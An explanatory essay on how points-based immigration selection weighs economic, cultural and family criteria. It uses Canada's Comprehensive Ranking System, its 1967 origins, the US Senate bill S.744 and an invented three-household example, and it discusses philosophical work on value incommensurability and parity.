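# Weighting economic, cultural and family criteria in one scoring system: how it is done, justified and contested

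## What a scoring system with several criteria does

Governments and public agencies often have more applicants than places. One way to allocate the places is to score each applicant on several criteria, add the scores, and work down from the highest total until the places run out. A single system can combine very different criteria. Canada, for example, ranks candidates for skilled immigration on a grid called the Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS). *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry’s Federal High Skilled Programs*, a discussion paper from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the ministry that runs the grid, lists points for age, schooling and work experience, but also up to 50 points for French and 15 for a brother or sister in the country. The ministry has since added points for high-wage work, a change it announced in *Canada refocusing Express Entry on top talent that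 drives economic growth* (2026). To put such different criteria on one grid, someone had to decide how many points a sibling should earn relative to a university degree.

### Selection and placement

Deciding who gets a place (selection) is a different task from deciding which place each person gets (placement). In a selection round on 26 November 2026, Canada invited 600 candidates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics occupations to apply for permanent residence, with a cut-off of 547 CRS points (satinderbains, 2026, *Express Entry Draw November 26, 2026 Issues 600 New ITAs*). In a placement trial between 2020 and 2023, Switzerland's migration authority recommended one of the country's 26 cantons for each of about 2,000 refugee cases (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*).

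In selection, each person has one total, and the agency compares the totals. In placement, each household i has a separate total S(i, t) for every possible town t, because a mason might find work sooner in one town and have a sister in another. The agency assigns each household a town t(i) so as to maximise the sum S(1, t(1)) + S(2, t(2)) + … without overfilling any town. A household may therefore end up in its second-best town because another household would lose more by giving up the slot. Placement is harder when cases arrive one by one, as they did in Switzerland, where officers had to place each case before they knew who would come next. For the half of the cases that received an optimised recommendation, the software simulated the expected later arrivals and picked the feasible canton that least disturbed the slots those arrivals were likely to need.

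The Swiss software maximised one quantity, the predicted share of months in work over the first three years. It used native language and marital status only to predict work. Close family ties could affect a placement through a narrow legal exception, outside the score, and officers could override any recommendation. A score with one criterion needs no weights, which makes it look simpler and perhaps more neutral than it is. Outside the exceptions, this system placed no value on living near relatives for its own sake. People could not easily correct a placement afterwards, because Swiss law restricts moves between cantons, and only 5.4 per cent of the cases in the comparison group had moved within three years.

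### The weighted sum

When there is more than one criterion, the commonest way to combine them is the weighted sum. For three criteria it reads

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

Each x is a person's score on one criterion, each w is the weight that multiplies that score, and S is the total. The weights add up to 1, so if every score runs from 0 to 100, the total does too.

A weighted sum needs criteria, scales and weights. The criteria determine what counts. The scales turn facts into scores, so a scale for earnings needs a bottom, a top and a rule for the values in between. The weights determine how large a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. Suppose economy has a weight of 0.5 and family a weight of 0.25. A person who loses one point on economy then needs two more points on family to keep the same total, since 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2. In general, one point on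 the first criterion (economy) offsets w₁/w₃ points on the third (family). This ratio is the exchange rate between the two scores, and anyone who builds a weighted sum sets it, even unintentionally.

Many official grids weight criteria implicitly, by giving each one a different maximum. *The Immigration Program* (1974), a Canadian government paper, sets out a grid of 100 units: up to 20 for education and training, 15 each for personal qualities and for demand for the applicant's occupation, 10 each for skill, age, an arranged job and knowledge of English or French, and 5 each for job openings in the area of destination and for a relative in Canada. Dividing these maximums by 100 gives the weights, from 0.20 for education and training down to 0.05 for a relative. The units also show how much one criterion is worth in terms of another. An applicant earned one unit for each completed year of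 schooling or training and three or five units for a relative in Canada, so a relative counted for as much as three or five years of schooling or training, unless the applicant had already reached the education maximum.

A criterion can determine who is eligible instead of adding to the total score. *Express Entry Draw November 25, 2026 Issues 6,000 New ITAs* (satinderbains, 2026) reports that Canada invited 6,000 French speakers at a cut-off of 401 the day before its November 2026 round for scientists and engineers. Candidates had to speak French to enter the French-speaker round, which had a much lower cut-off, and points only ranked those who qualified.

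### Where points systems came from

Canada introduced the first points system for immigrants in 1967. Until then, officials and ministers had wide discretion. According to Triadafilopoulos's archival history, *Dismantling White Canada, 1947-1967*, the 1952 Immigration Act allowed the government to keep people out for their nationality, for "peculiar customs", or because they would probably not assimilate. It also barred the courts from interfering, so the minister's decision was final. New regulations in 1962 replaced nationality with skills but set no clear standard for how much skill was enough. Canada's trade commissioner in Jamaica had to ask his superiors what "skills" and "training" meant. George Davidson, the deputy minister, defended a stricter reading of the rules for West Indian applicants, arguing that they would be at a disadvantage in Canada and would need more skill to have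 an even chance.

Tom Kent, a later deputy minister, led the task force that replaced these rules. He wanted to identify the factors that help a person settle and to give each a relative weight, so that officers would judge applicants consistently and applicants would have less reason to distrust them. According to Pier 21's *Immigration Regulations, Order-in Council PC 1967-1616, 1967*, the resulting system had nine categories worth up to 100 points in total and admitted anyone with 50 or more as an independent immigrant. Close relatives of citizens and permanent residents stayed outside the points system.

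Historians and economists explain the origin of Canada's points system somewhat differently. *Using a point system for selecting immigrants*, a survey by a labour economist, gives considerable attention to employers, who were getting family-sponsored immigrants whose skills they could not use. Triadafilopoulos mainly emphasises charges of racism from Commonwealth governments abroad and from churches, unions and minority organisations at home. His archival evidence on motives is strong, but it is compatible with the economic explanation, since the same officials also worried about unskilled relatives arriving in large numbers. Points let them remove race from the rules while keeping control of immigration. Pier 21 notes that immigration from Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Africa rose significantly afterwards. Points are unlikely to be the only cause, because Canada was opening immigration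 offices outside Europe in the same period.

Officers kept some discretion under the new system. They awarded the units for personal qualities after an interview, and *The Immigration Program* acknowledges that on this factor "they can and do differ". An officer could also set the total aside if a senior colleague agreed. One of the paper's examples is an applicant who scores well on everything but whose wife and children turn out at the interview to have no desire to migrate. By February 1974, some applicants with extremely poor job prospects in Canada were earning ample units on other factors, so the government began to require at least one unit for occupational demand, or else an arranged job or an occupation with a certified shortage. Until then, the designers had held that no single factor should be conclusive.

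Other countries followed. Australia adopted points in 1988 or 1989 (accounts differ), New Zealand in 1991 and the United Kingdom in 2001.

### Why administrations like them

Points systems are an alternative to three older ways of allocating places: the case-by-case judgement that Kent wanted to constrain, queues, and selection by employers. In the United States, employers choose the workers they need and the government screens them. The Migration Policy Institute's *Competing Approaches to Selecting Economic Immigrants* compares this model with points systems and finds that most countries now combine the two, for instance by giving points for a job offer.

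Scoring systems appeal partly because they are consistent. Two officers who apply the same grid to the same documents should reach the same total, while two officers asked whether a person would "assimilate" could not be expected to agree. Visible rules also save work. Applicants can score themselves, as *Using a point system for selecting immigrants* points out, and the office can then spend its time on the candidates who are likely to qualify. However, only observable traits can earn points, so the score leaves out motivation and innate ability, however much they affect how people fare.

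Canada's faster processing of skilled workers probably comes more from ranking candidates than from awarding them points. Its federal skilled-worker programmes used to process paper applications in the order they arrived, and anyone could apply. Since 2015 candidates have entered an online pool, called Express Entry, and only those with the highest CRS scores are invited to apply. The ministry reports that it now meets a six-month standard in 80 per cent of cases, and the Migration Policy Institute credits the system with smaller backlogs. Under a pass mark, such as the 50 points required in 1967, everyone who reaches it qualifies, so a queue forms when there are too many of them. Under a ranking, the ministry decides how many applications it wants and the cut-off depends on the scores in the pool, so a total that was high enough one month may be too low the next.

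Governments also have political reasons for using points systems. The Migration Policy Institute's *Selecting Economic Stream Immigrants through Points Systems* was written in 2007, when several European countries were considering introducing them. It argues that a points system shows the public that the government is in charge, rather than employers or immigrant families, and adds that "the appearance of impartiality discourages individual-level challenges". That is an advantage for a ministry, but it may not be for an applicant with a good objection, particularly if the objection is to the grid itself rather than to how an officer filled it in.

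### Three households and one place

An invented case shows what the weights do. Three households, Ash, Birch and Cedar, compete for one place. The agency scores each from 0 to 100 on economy (expected earnings), culture (the chance to keep up a language or cultural practice) and family (the chance to live with relatives).

The economy score comes from predicted yearly earnings, on a scale where 20,000 euros earns 0 points and 50,000 euros earns 100:

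x₁ = 100 × (earnings − 20,000) / 30,000.

Each point is thus worth 300 euros a year. For the moment the culture and family scores can stand as given.

| Household | Predicted yearly earnings | Economy | Culture | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | €47,000 | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Birch | €38,000 | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| Cedar | €26,000 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

With equal weights of a third each, the total is the average of the three scores, and Birch wins. If the agency puts 60 per cent on economy and 20 per cent on each of the others, Ash wins with a total of 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 66. If it puts the 60 per cent on family instead, Cedar wins by a wide margin.

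| Weights (economy / culture / family) | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 50 | 56.7 | 53.3 | Birch |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 66 | 58 | 40 | Ash |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 46 | 42 | 68 | Cedar |

The households are the same in every row. Even if an agency could predict their earnings to the nearest euro, it would not know whom to admit until someone set the weights, because the facts about the three households don't determine their order on their own. Equal weights are also a choice, and here they commit the agency to treating 300 euros of yearly earnings as worth exactly one point of family life.

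Facts alone sometimes settle a comparison. A fourth household that scored below Birch on all three criteria would rank below Birch under any positive weights. But Ash, Birch and Cedar each lead on one criterion, so the ranking of any two of them depends on the weights.

Two philosophical ideas, value pluralism and incommensurability, may explain the difficulty. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic goods that do not reduce to one. A pluralist would say that living with one's family is good in its own right, not merely as a source of income or pleasure. Two goods are incommensurable when their value cannot be measured on a common scale. If earnings and family life are incommensurable, an exchange rate of 300 euros per point does not measure how much value each has, though philosophers disagree about whether the agency could still have good reason to prefer one household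 to another.

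## Deciding what each criterion is there to count

An agency can have two reasons for including a criterion in a score. The criterion may be a predictor, which earns points because it helps to forecast something else the agency wants, such as high earnings, or an end, which earns points because the agency values it for its own sake. Having a brother in the country could be either. The agency might think that newcomers with relatives nearby find work sooner, or that it is good for siblings to live near each other. The applicant sees the same points either way, but a study showing that siblings do nothing for earnings would undermine only the criterion's use as a predictor of earnings.

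A little algebra separates the two. Let f be a household's family score, and suppose that its economy score is a + b·f, where a comes from education, experience and so on, and b is the number of economy points that one family point adds. If the agency also values family life for its own sake, with weight w₃, these two criteria together contribute

w₁(a + b·f) + w₃f = w₁a + (w₁b + w₃)f.

Each family point is therefore worth w₁b + w₃. The agency can estimate b from earnings data, and if b is zero, the term w₁b disappears, but earnings data cannot settle what w₃ ought to be. A points grid lists only the sum, so an applicant cannot tell how much of it rests on a forecast, and after a few years and a change of minister, the agency may not be sure either.

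In the invented case, Cedar won the place when family had a weight of 0.6. Suppose the agency then learns that living near relatives has no effect on earnings. Cedar keeps the place if the agency values family life for its own sake. But if the agency counted family only as a sign of future earnings, it should now ignore Cedar's 90 points for family, which would put Cedar last.

### What Canada's family and French points were for

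Canada added points for siblings and for strong French to the CRS in June 2017. *Express Entry improvements* (2017), a background note from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), justifies the 15 sibling points on the grounds that newcomers with siblings in Canada integrate better. It justifies the French points, then 15 or 30, on the grounds that French speakers contribute to the "growth, vitality and prosperity" of Francophone minority communities. Neither reason is directly about a candidate's earnings, but IRCC's press release, *Express Entry to begin awarding additional points to candidates with siblings* (2017), adds the economic argument that better-integrated workers put their skills to use sooner. So from the start, having a sibling in Canada counted mainly as a predictor of integration.

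The French points look more like an end, and the way the ministry set their size supports that reading. In 2020 it raised them to 25 for French speakers and 50 for people who also know English. The announcement, which survives in Settlement At Work's *Additional points in Express Entry to help increase Francophone immigration outside Quebec*, explains that existing tools would not bring French speakers to 4.4 per cent of admissions outside Quebec by 2023, and that more points could. The ministry was choosing a weight to reach a number of admissions. How much French speakers earn had no part in that calculation. (French also counts elsewhere in the CRS as an ordinary language skill, alongside English, and there the reason is economic.)

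The extra points for bilingual candidates complicate this a little, because it is not obvious why knowing English should double the bonus if the only aim was to keep French-speaking communities alive. A bilingual newcomer may be more likely to find work and stay in a town where most people speak English. The ministry may also have wanted bilingual workers for their own sake, as it has since said.

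The purpose is clearer for spouses. A candidate whose husband or wife is coming too can earn up to 40 points for the spouse's education, language skills and Canadian work experience, but none for the couple being together. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada explains that these points are meant to capture how the spouse's traits affect the candidate's own economic outcomes.

### The April 2026 proposal

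In its April 2026 discussion paper, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada reported that siblings, spousal traits and study in Canada were "relatively weaker predictors" of economic outcomes than age, education, language and Canadian work experience. It was therefore considering removing or changing the points for these three criteria and for French.

| Criterion | Points | Reason for the points | Case for removing or changing them |
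|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling in Canada | 15 | Better integration | Weaker predictor of economic outcomes |
| Strong French | 25, or 50 with English | Vitality of Francophone minorities; labour needs | Weaker predictor; separate rounds work better |
| Spouse's traits | Up to 40 | Effect on the candidate's economic outcomes | Weaker predictor; can lower a couple's score |

The finding is a good reason to drop the spousal points, since their only purpose was prediction. It is a weaker reason to drop the sibling points, which may have been meant to help people integrate, because a study of earnings can only partly show whether siblings do that. It is no reason to drop the French bonus if French is valued as an end in itself.

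"Weaker predictor" also needs explaining. The fullest published test of such factors is *Which immigration selection factors best predict the earnings of economic principal applicants?* by Picot, Xu and colleagues (2020). It used tax records to test how well traits known at arrival predicted the later earnings of skilled immigrants who arrived between 2005 and 2015. The researchers removed each trait in turn from the full statistical model and measured how much less of the variation in earnings the model explained. For earnings in the first two full years, removing Canadian work experience reduced the explained variation by 5.3 to 8.4 percentage points, while removing language reduced it by 0.9 to 1.5. The spouse's traits made little difference. The study could not test siblings because the records for those years did not include them, so the ministry's finding on siblings must rest on later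 work.

Even the full model explained only 15 to 17 per cent of the variation in early earnings. A "strong" predictor here is strong only compared with the others, and most of what makes one skilled immigrant earn more than another is not recorded on the application form.

Picot and colleagues also distinguish how much of the overall variation a trait explains from how much difference it makes to the people who have it. A rare trait can explain little of the variation even if it makes a large difference to those people. If a share p of candidates have a trait that raises the logarithm of earnings by d, and the trait is unrelated to the others, it explains p(1 − p)d² of the variation. In an invented example, a trait raises earnings by about 22 per cent (d = 0.2) and the total variance of log earnings is 1. The trait explains 1 per cent of the variation if half the candidates have it, but only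 about 0.2 per cent if one in twenty does, although it helps each of them just as much. An agency that wants to forecast an individual's earnings should base the points on d. The share of variation explained shows how much accuracy the whole ranking would lose if the agency dropped the trait, which is relevant when the aim is a simpler grid.

### How bringing a spouse can cost points

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) concedes that the spousal grid has sometimes reduced a candidate's score and chance of an invitation, and that this may have affected decisions about migrating as a family. Under IRCC's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*, a candidate with an accompanying spouse earns up to 40 fewer points for the same age, education, language and work experience, and the couple can regain those points only through the spouse's own traits. A candidate whose spouse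 stays behind is scored as a single person.

One example is a 29-year-old applicant with a bachelor's degree, one year of ordinary skilled work in Canada, and English at level 9 of the Canadian Language Benchmarks in all four abilities.

| | Coming alone | With a spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 110 | 100 |
| Education | 120 | 112 |
| English | 124 | 116 |
| Canadian work experience | 40 | 35 |
| Spouse's traits | – | 2 |
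| Subtotal | 394 | 365 |

The spouse here finished secondary school and has little English and no Canadian work experience. Bringing that spouse lowers the candidate's score by 29 points, nearly twice the number awarded for a sibling in Canada. A spouse with a master's degree, excellent English and five years of work in Canada would earn the full 40 points, putting the couple 9 points ahead of the single candidate. *The Future of Express Entry* (Ing, 2026), an immigration lawyer's summary of the proposals, describes losing points by bringing a spouse as common.

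The grid gives a candidate near the cut-off a reason to leave a spouse behind, perhaps to sponsor him or her later, though nobody seems to have designed it to separate couples. Couples and single people have the same maximum score, and each part of the grid makes sense as a forecast. The same risk arises with any predictor that involves something people value for other reasons, so the agency may penalize family life even if it assigned it no weight.

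### French by separate rounds

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada argues that the bonus points for French may no longer be necessary. The bonus makes French speakers more likely to be invited but does not guarantee that any particular number will be. Since 2023 the ministry has also been able to hold invitation rounds for French speakers alone, which it argues are a more effective way to invite them. This case against the points does not depend on what they predict, and the aim of inviting French speakers would stay the same.

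The scale of the rounds makes this believable. According to Ing, Canada issued 30,500 invitations in the French category in the first half of 2026, against 37,250 in rounds for people who already had Canadian work experience. The targets have also risen well above 4.4 per cent. IRCC's *Supplementary Information for the 2027-2029 Immigration Levels Plan* (2026) sets the French-speaking share of permanent admissions outside Quebec at 9.5 per cent for 2027 and 12 per cent for 2029.

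The law does, however, require the ministry to describe these rounds in economic terms. Under section 10.3 of Department of Justice Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001), a minister who creates a category for invitation rounds must state the economic goal it supports. The ministry did so when it announced the first French round in IRCC's *Canada announces First-Ever Express Entry invitations for French-speaking newcomers* (2023), citing economic growth through Francophone immigration while "recognizing this enriches and strengthens these communities". The economic goal may well be sincere, since a town needs workers to keep its French school open. But because the law accepts only one kind of reason, the official reasons are imperfect evidence of what the criterion is for. The targets are better evidence because they count French speakers and have nothing to do with wages.

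### The change of November 2026

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada acted first on the part of the paper that added points. It announced in October 2026 that it would emphasise factors linked to stronger economic outcomes more, and a new "labour market integration" factor took effect on 3 November. The factor is worth up to 150 points, or 140 for a candidate with an accompanying spouse. Previously, Canadian work experience could earn a single candidate at most 80 points.

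A candidate can now earn points for Canadian work experience or for a job offer. IRCC's *Changes to Express Entry for high-wage occupations* (2026) explains that someone who has both gets only the higher of the two scores. Only experience can earn the maximum of 150 points, with up to 80 for its length and up to 70 for a year or more in a high-wage occupation. IRCC identifies these occupations by the typical wage of the job, not the candidate's own pay. A job offer alone earns 50, 70 or 100 points in a high-wage occupation and none in any other.

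The current IRCC grid keeps all the family and French points: 15 for a sibling, 25 or 50 for French, and up to 40 for a spouse's traits. It also keeps the lower scale for couples, so the problem the ministry admitted in April remained after the November change. But the relative weight of these criteria has changed, because a year in a job in the lowest high-wage band now adds 20 points, more than a sibling does, and a year in the top band adds 70.

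### The case for a purely economic programme

The government's answer to the objection that this neglects families is that the CRS ranks people for economic immigration, and family immigration is separate. Section 12 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act provides for selecting the economic class on people's "ability to become economically established in Canada", and the family class on their relationship to a citizen or permanent resident. People in the family class do not compete with economic applicants for points. IRCC plans 380,000 permanent admissions a year from 2027 to 2029, with 21.3 per cent (about 81,000 people) in the family class and 64.4 per cent in the economic class.

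This is a good argument. The objectives in section 3 of the Act include economic prosperity, a stronger social and cultural fabric, support for minority official-language communities and the reunion of families, but a law with several objectives does not have to pursue all of them in every programme. An agency can also see more easily whether a programme is working if each objective has its own. The size of the family class is therefore the first thing to check, before the CRS, when judging whether family counts for too little in Canada.

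The answer leaves a gap for siblings. Section 12 names spouses, partners, children and parents, and leaves other relatives to the regulations, which let a Canadian sponsor a brother or sister only in narrow cases, mainly when the sibling is an orphan under 18. For most adult siblings, the 15 points are the only recognition of the relationship in the CRS ranking. Outside that ranking, the separate grid for the Federal Skilled Worker Program, one of the programmes that feed the Express Entry pool, gives 5 points for a relative in Canada, including an adult brother or sister, and some provincial programmes also consider siblings. If Canada dropped the 15 points because they predict earnings poorly, it would also be deciding, perhaps unintentionally, that the tie between adult siblings has no value of its own in the ranking.

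The Act does not clearly require a purely predictive score either. Section 10.3 lets the minister set "the basis on which an eligible foreign national may be ranked" and attaches the economic-goal condition to categories, not to points. Everyone in the pool has already met the entry conditions of an economic programme. Ranking them partly by French or by family is a policy choice that the ministry has made since 2017.

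### Points in place of a family stream: the US bill of 2013

S.744, a bill the US Senate passed in 2013, would have created between 120,000 and 250,000 visas a year for people selected by points, split equally between separate high-skilled and less-skilled tracks. The House of Representatives never voted on it.

According to *Defining “Desirable” Immigrants*, a critical fact sheet from the American Immigration Council, siblings of US citizens and citizens' married sons and daughters over 31 would have earned 10 out of a possible 85 points in the less-skilled track, where employment could earn 40. In the high-skilled track, they would have earned 10 out of 100, compared with 50 for employment and entrepreneurship and 15 for education.

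Ten points out of 85 is a far larger share than Canada gives a sibling, but the bill would have absorbed the existing visas for siblings and adult married children into the points system. A relationship that had been enough to qualify someone for a visa queue would have become a modest bonus in a competition based mainly on work. Canada's points for siblings took nothing away from the family class. Judging the family criteria by weight alone would therefore make the bill look more generous to relatives than Canada's system, when it was less generous.

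The American Immigration Council makes two arguments for counting family ties. The first is that relatives help newcomers find jobs and credit, and that women are more likely to take paid work when a grandparent or aunt can look after the children. These are predictions that data could refute. The second is that preserving families is a core American value. The two arguments are compatible, and advocates understandably use both, but they carry different risks. Advocates who defend family points mainly as a route to employment will have little other support for them if the employment data don't show that effect.

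### Whose good is it?

Once an agency has decided that something is an end, it still has to decide whose benefit to count. Economic potential, for example, may matter because a migrant's work brings tax revenue and fills vacancies in the host country, or because the earnings improve the migrant's own life. These aims need different measures. A host country interested in revenue would measure what the migrant will earn after arrival, while someone interested in the migrant's welfare would measure how much more that is than the migrant would have earned otherwise.

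In the invented case, suppose that Ash would earn 47,000 euros a year with the place and 44,000 without it, Birch 38,000 and 25,000, and Cedar 26,000 and 6,000. Ash then gains 3,000 euros a year from the place, Birch 13,000 and Cedar 20,000, which reverses the original order. Canada's score was built to forecast earnings in Canada, so it measures the benefit to the host country rather than the applicant's gain. Neither measure includes what the country of origin loses when, say, a nurse leaves.

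Earnings also leave out unpaid work. The American Immigration Council makes this point about the less-skilled track of S.744, where a full-time carer could get 10 points. It argues that, even in purely economic terms, the bill undervalued women who raise children and look after the sick.

"Culture" is the most ambiguous of the three criteria. It can mean the applicant's chance to keep up a language or practice, the survival of a minority community already in the country, or how well the applicant fits in with the majority. Suppose Birch speaks a minority language that a few thousand people in the region still use. Birch's culture score of 90 then makes sense as a measure of the household's own cultural life, and the community would probably welcome another family. If the agency means fit with the majority, Birch might score 10 and Ash, who has no such community to join but speaks the majority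 language perfectly, might score 80. With Cedar's scores unchanged and all weights still a third, Ash now gets 70, Cedar 53.3 and Birch 30, which moves Birch from first place to last.

Canada's French points serve a minority community, at least outside Quebec. Candidates earn them with a test certificate, whether or not they want to live in French. That is consistent with the purpose, but someone who speaks excellent French and never intends to use it again gets the same 25 or 50 points as someone who would move to a small Francophone town.

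### Is family a benefit or a right?

An agency can give points for living with one's family if it is a benefit, and let a large enough gain on other criteria outweigh it. But if living with one's family is a right, it should not be part of a weighted sum, because applicants should not have to outscore others to exercise a right.

In *The Ethics of Immigration*, Joseph Carens (2013) defends a right to admission for close family. Carens ultimately favours open borders, but he assumes here that states may control admission. He argues that people have a deep interest both in living with their spouses and children and in remaining in the society where they have put down roots. A state that refuses entry to a resident's spouse makes the resident choose between these interests, so on this view it chiefly wrongs the resident.

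Matthew Lister (2010), in *Immigration, Association, and the Family*, reaches a similar conclusion from freedom of association. Some philosophers defend border control by comparing the state to a club, which may choose its members. Lister replies that citizens have associations too, and that a family is a far more intimate one than a state. The state therefore has a duty to admit some family members, which it owes to its current citizens rather than to the outsiders who want to come. This argument supports something like Canada's family class. It offers weaker support for the 15 sibling points, since adult siblings usually have separate households, and it supports a household like Cedar only if Cedar's relatives are already members and the tie is close enough.

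In *Family Migration Schemes and Liberal Neutrality* (2016), Luara Ferracioli doubts that families are a special case in immigration. Whatever makes family relationships valuable, such as care, intimacy and a shared history, is also present in some friendships and creative partnerships, and a liberal state is supposed to let individuals decide which relationships matter most to them. Ferracioli concludes that defenders of border control must accept that states have either a much narrower right to exclude than they assumed, because friends have claims too, or a much broader one, because families have none.

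For young children the objection seems weak, since a child depends on particular adults and cannot replace them. The objection is harder to answer for adult siblings. The CRS gives 15 points for a brother the candidate has not spoken to in ten years and none for a lifelong friend who has offered a spare room and an introduction to an employer. One can defend this on practical grounds, because a birth certificate is easier to check than a friendship, but that doesn't show that the sibling relationship is worth more.

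### Selection by skill and by culture

Carens accepts that states may use likely economic contribution to choose among applicants who have no special claim to admission. David Miller (2016) agrees in *Strangers in Our Midst*, a defence of the state's right to limit immigration, but adds that the state owes the people it rejects a reason connected with its legitimate purposes. This condition allows a state to favour electricians when they are in short supply, but not to select by skin colour.

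Désirée Lim (2017), in *Selecting Immigrants by Skill*, argues that skill selection can be wrongful discrimination too. One way to support this is to extend Michael Blake's point that barring immigrants of a certain race insults a country's own citizens of that race, by treating people like them as undesirable. Ranking applicants by wage may likewise insult the country's own cleaners and care workers. One reply is that a wage criterion reflects a need for certain work rather than a view of anybody's worth, and that people can acquire skills but not a race. But opportunities to acquire skills are very unequal, as the American Immigration Council notes of women in countries where girls get less schooling. How a government explains its policy probably matters a good deal to the charge of insult, but it doesn't change the inequality of opportunity.

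Cultural criteria have a worse history. Under Canada's 1952 Immigration Act, judgements about culture often served as a proxy for judgements about race. Critics conclude that a score for cultural fit would be a disguised form of discrimination by origin. Carens rules out selection by race, ethnicity or religion for similar reasons, but he allows states to consider knowledge of an official language.

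Even a language criterion has this problem. Picot and colleagues note that country of origin has a large effect on immigrants' earnings, but they left it out of their models because using it in selection could be discriminatory. They also warn that including it could have changed the measured effect of language, since the two are correlated. Some of what a language score predicts may therefore be due to country of origin, so an agency that refuses to score nationality may still give it a little weight through language, even in a purely economic system.

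Defenders of cultural criteria reply with Miller's view that citizens have a legitimate interest in the future of their public culture. A common language makes it possible to argue about politics, deal with a school or join a union, and people of any origin can learn it. A further reason applies to minority languages. Will Kymlicka argues in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that a state cannot be neutral about language, because it has to run its schools and offices in some language, and that minorities may need special protection to keep their culture, while the majority keeps its own without effort. Newcomers to most Canadian cities outside Quebec will learn English because they need it in daily life, but few will learn French unless someone gives them a reason to.

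This reply works fairly well for the French points. They reward an ability that a test can check, in a language with official status, for the sake of a community that immigration would otherwise dilute. The reply does not justify points for religion, dress or family customs, which a person should not have to give up to be a citizen. And English-speaking candidates still lose places to French speakers with lower scores, sometimes much lower, for a purpose that is not theirs. Under Miller's condition, Canada owes them the real reason, and economic growth may be only part of it.

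## Judging whether the goods can share one scale

An agency may know why it counts earnings, culture and family and still doubt that a single total can represent all three. Doubts about common measures began in geometry. The Pythagoreans, a Greek school that hoped to explain the world through whole numbers and their ratios, discovered that no such ratio equals a square's diagonal divided by its side. Mathematicians call such lengths incommensurable, because they lack a common measure. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, repeats a legend that the gods, or perhaps other Pythagoreans, drowned the man who made this public. But both lengths fit on the scale of real numbers, and the diagonal is visibly longer.

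### Plural, incommensurable, incomparable

Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic goods, is the mildest of the claims that raise problems for scoring. Its best-known modern defender is Isaiah Berlin. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) traces the use of "incommensurable" in modern ethics to his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Chang reads Berlin as mainly arguing that basic goods conflict: justice may require a punishment that mercy would spare. An agency choosing which of three households gets a single place faces this kind of conflict, but conflict alone does not rule out a score, since bread and shoes also compete for a shopper's money and can still be compared by price.

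A further claim is that the goods lack a common measure, so nobody could say how many units of family life equal a year's wages. Aristotle thought some goods were too different for money to measure, although he hinted that a stipulated unit might do for practical purposes. Points are such a unit. Canada's ministry, for example, set the 15 points for a sibling by decision, not by measuring what siblings are worth.

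Goods may be comparable even if they have no common unit. Few people would hesitate to choose a household with excellent job prospects over one whose only claim is an annual lunch with a second cousin, though no unit measures both claims.

Joseph Raz goes further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equally good. Raz calls such options "incommensurable", but calling them "incomparable" distinguishes this claim from the one about units.

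An agency filling one place needs only to rank Ash, Birch and Cedar, which it could do without a common unit. A weighted sum also requires a fixed exchange rate between the scores. If Ash and Cedar are incomparable, the agency cannot even rank all three.

A comparison must also be made in some respect, which Chang calls its covering consideration. Mozart can be better than Michelangelo only in a particular respect, such as creativity or skill at chess. The covering consideration can be just a list, such as "suitability for the place", meaning earnings, culture and family together. But the list has to stay the same throughout. If one officer compares Ash and Cedar by what the host country gains and another by what the households gain, any disagreement between them does not show that anything is incomparable, because they are answering different questions.

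### The small-improvement argument

Raz's test for incomparability is now called the small-improvement argument, a name Chang (2002) gave it in *The Possibility of Parity*. Applied to Ash and Cedar, the argument has three premises.

1. Neither Ash nor Cedar is the better choice for the place.
2. Ash earning 47,500 euros a year is a better choice than Ash earning 47,000.
3. Ash earning 47,500 euros is still not a better choice than Cedar.

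If Ash and Cedar were equally good, anything better than Ash would also be better than Cedar. The raise makes Ash better than it was but not better than Cedar, so the two were not equally good before it. Since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them. Raz's own example compares a career in law with one as a clarinettist. Chang adds 1,000 dollars to a lawyer's salary and finds that this need not make the legal career better than one in philosophy.

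No weighted sum can reproduce these judgements, because it always puts one household first or ties them and cannot leave them unranked. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for culture, 0.383 for economy and 0.417 for family, so that Ash and Cedar tie at about 55.2 points each. A raise of 500 euros adds 1.67 points to Ash's economy score and 0.64 to its total, which puts Ash first. The raise would break a tie under any other weights too, as long as economy has a positive weight.

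Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Ash is the better choice if Ash's earnings are high enough, and Cedar is better if they are low enough. Suppose that one extra euro a year can never take Ash from being worse than Cedar to being better. Then at some level of earnings in between, Ash is neither better nor worse. Ash cannot be equal to Cedar at that level, because then fifty cents less would make Ash worse and fifty cents more would make Ash better, so one euro would take Ash from worse to better.

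### Four readings of the judgement

Philosophers disagree about what the judgement shows, and each reading gives the designer of a scoring system different advice.

| Reading | How Ash and Cedar stand | Advice to a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Look for more evidence |
| Incomparability | No comparison holds between them | Leave the tie open and settle it outside the score |
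| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Choose by commitment |
| Vagueness | "Better" has no sharp boundary in this case | Use a range of weights |

Ignorance explains the pattern well. Suppose the correct weight for economy lies between 0.30 and 0.45, but the officers do not know where. With culture still at 0.2, Cedar leads by 10 points at the bottom of that range and Ash leads by 8 at the top. The raise changes the winner only if the correct weight lies between about 0.378 and 0.383. The officers should therefore be almost as unsure after the raise as before, even though one household really is the better choice. The argument needs the premise that neither household is better, but the officers can report only that neither seems better to them.

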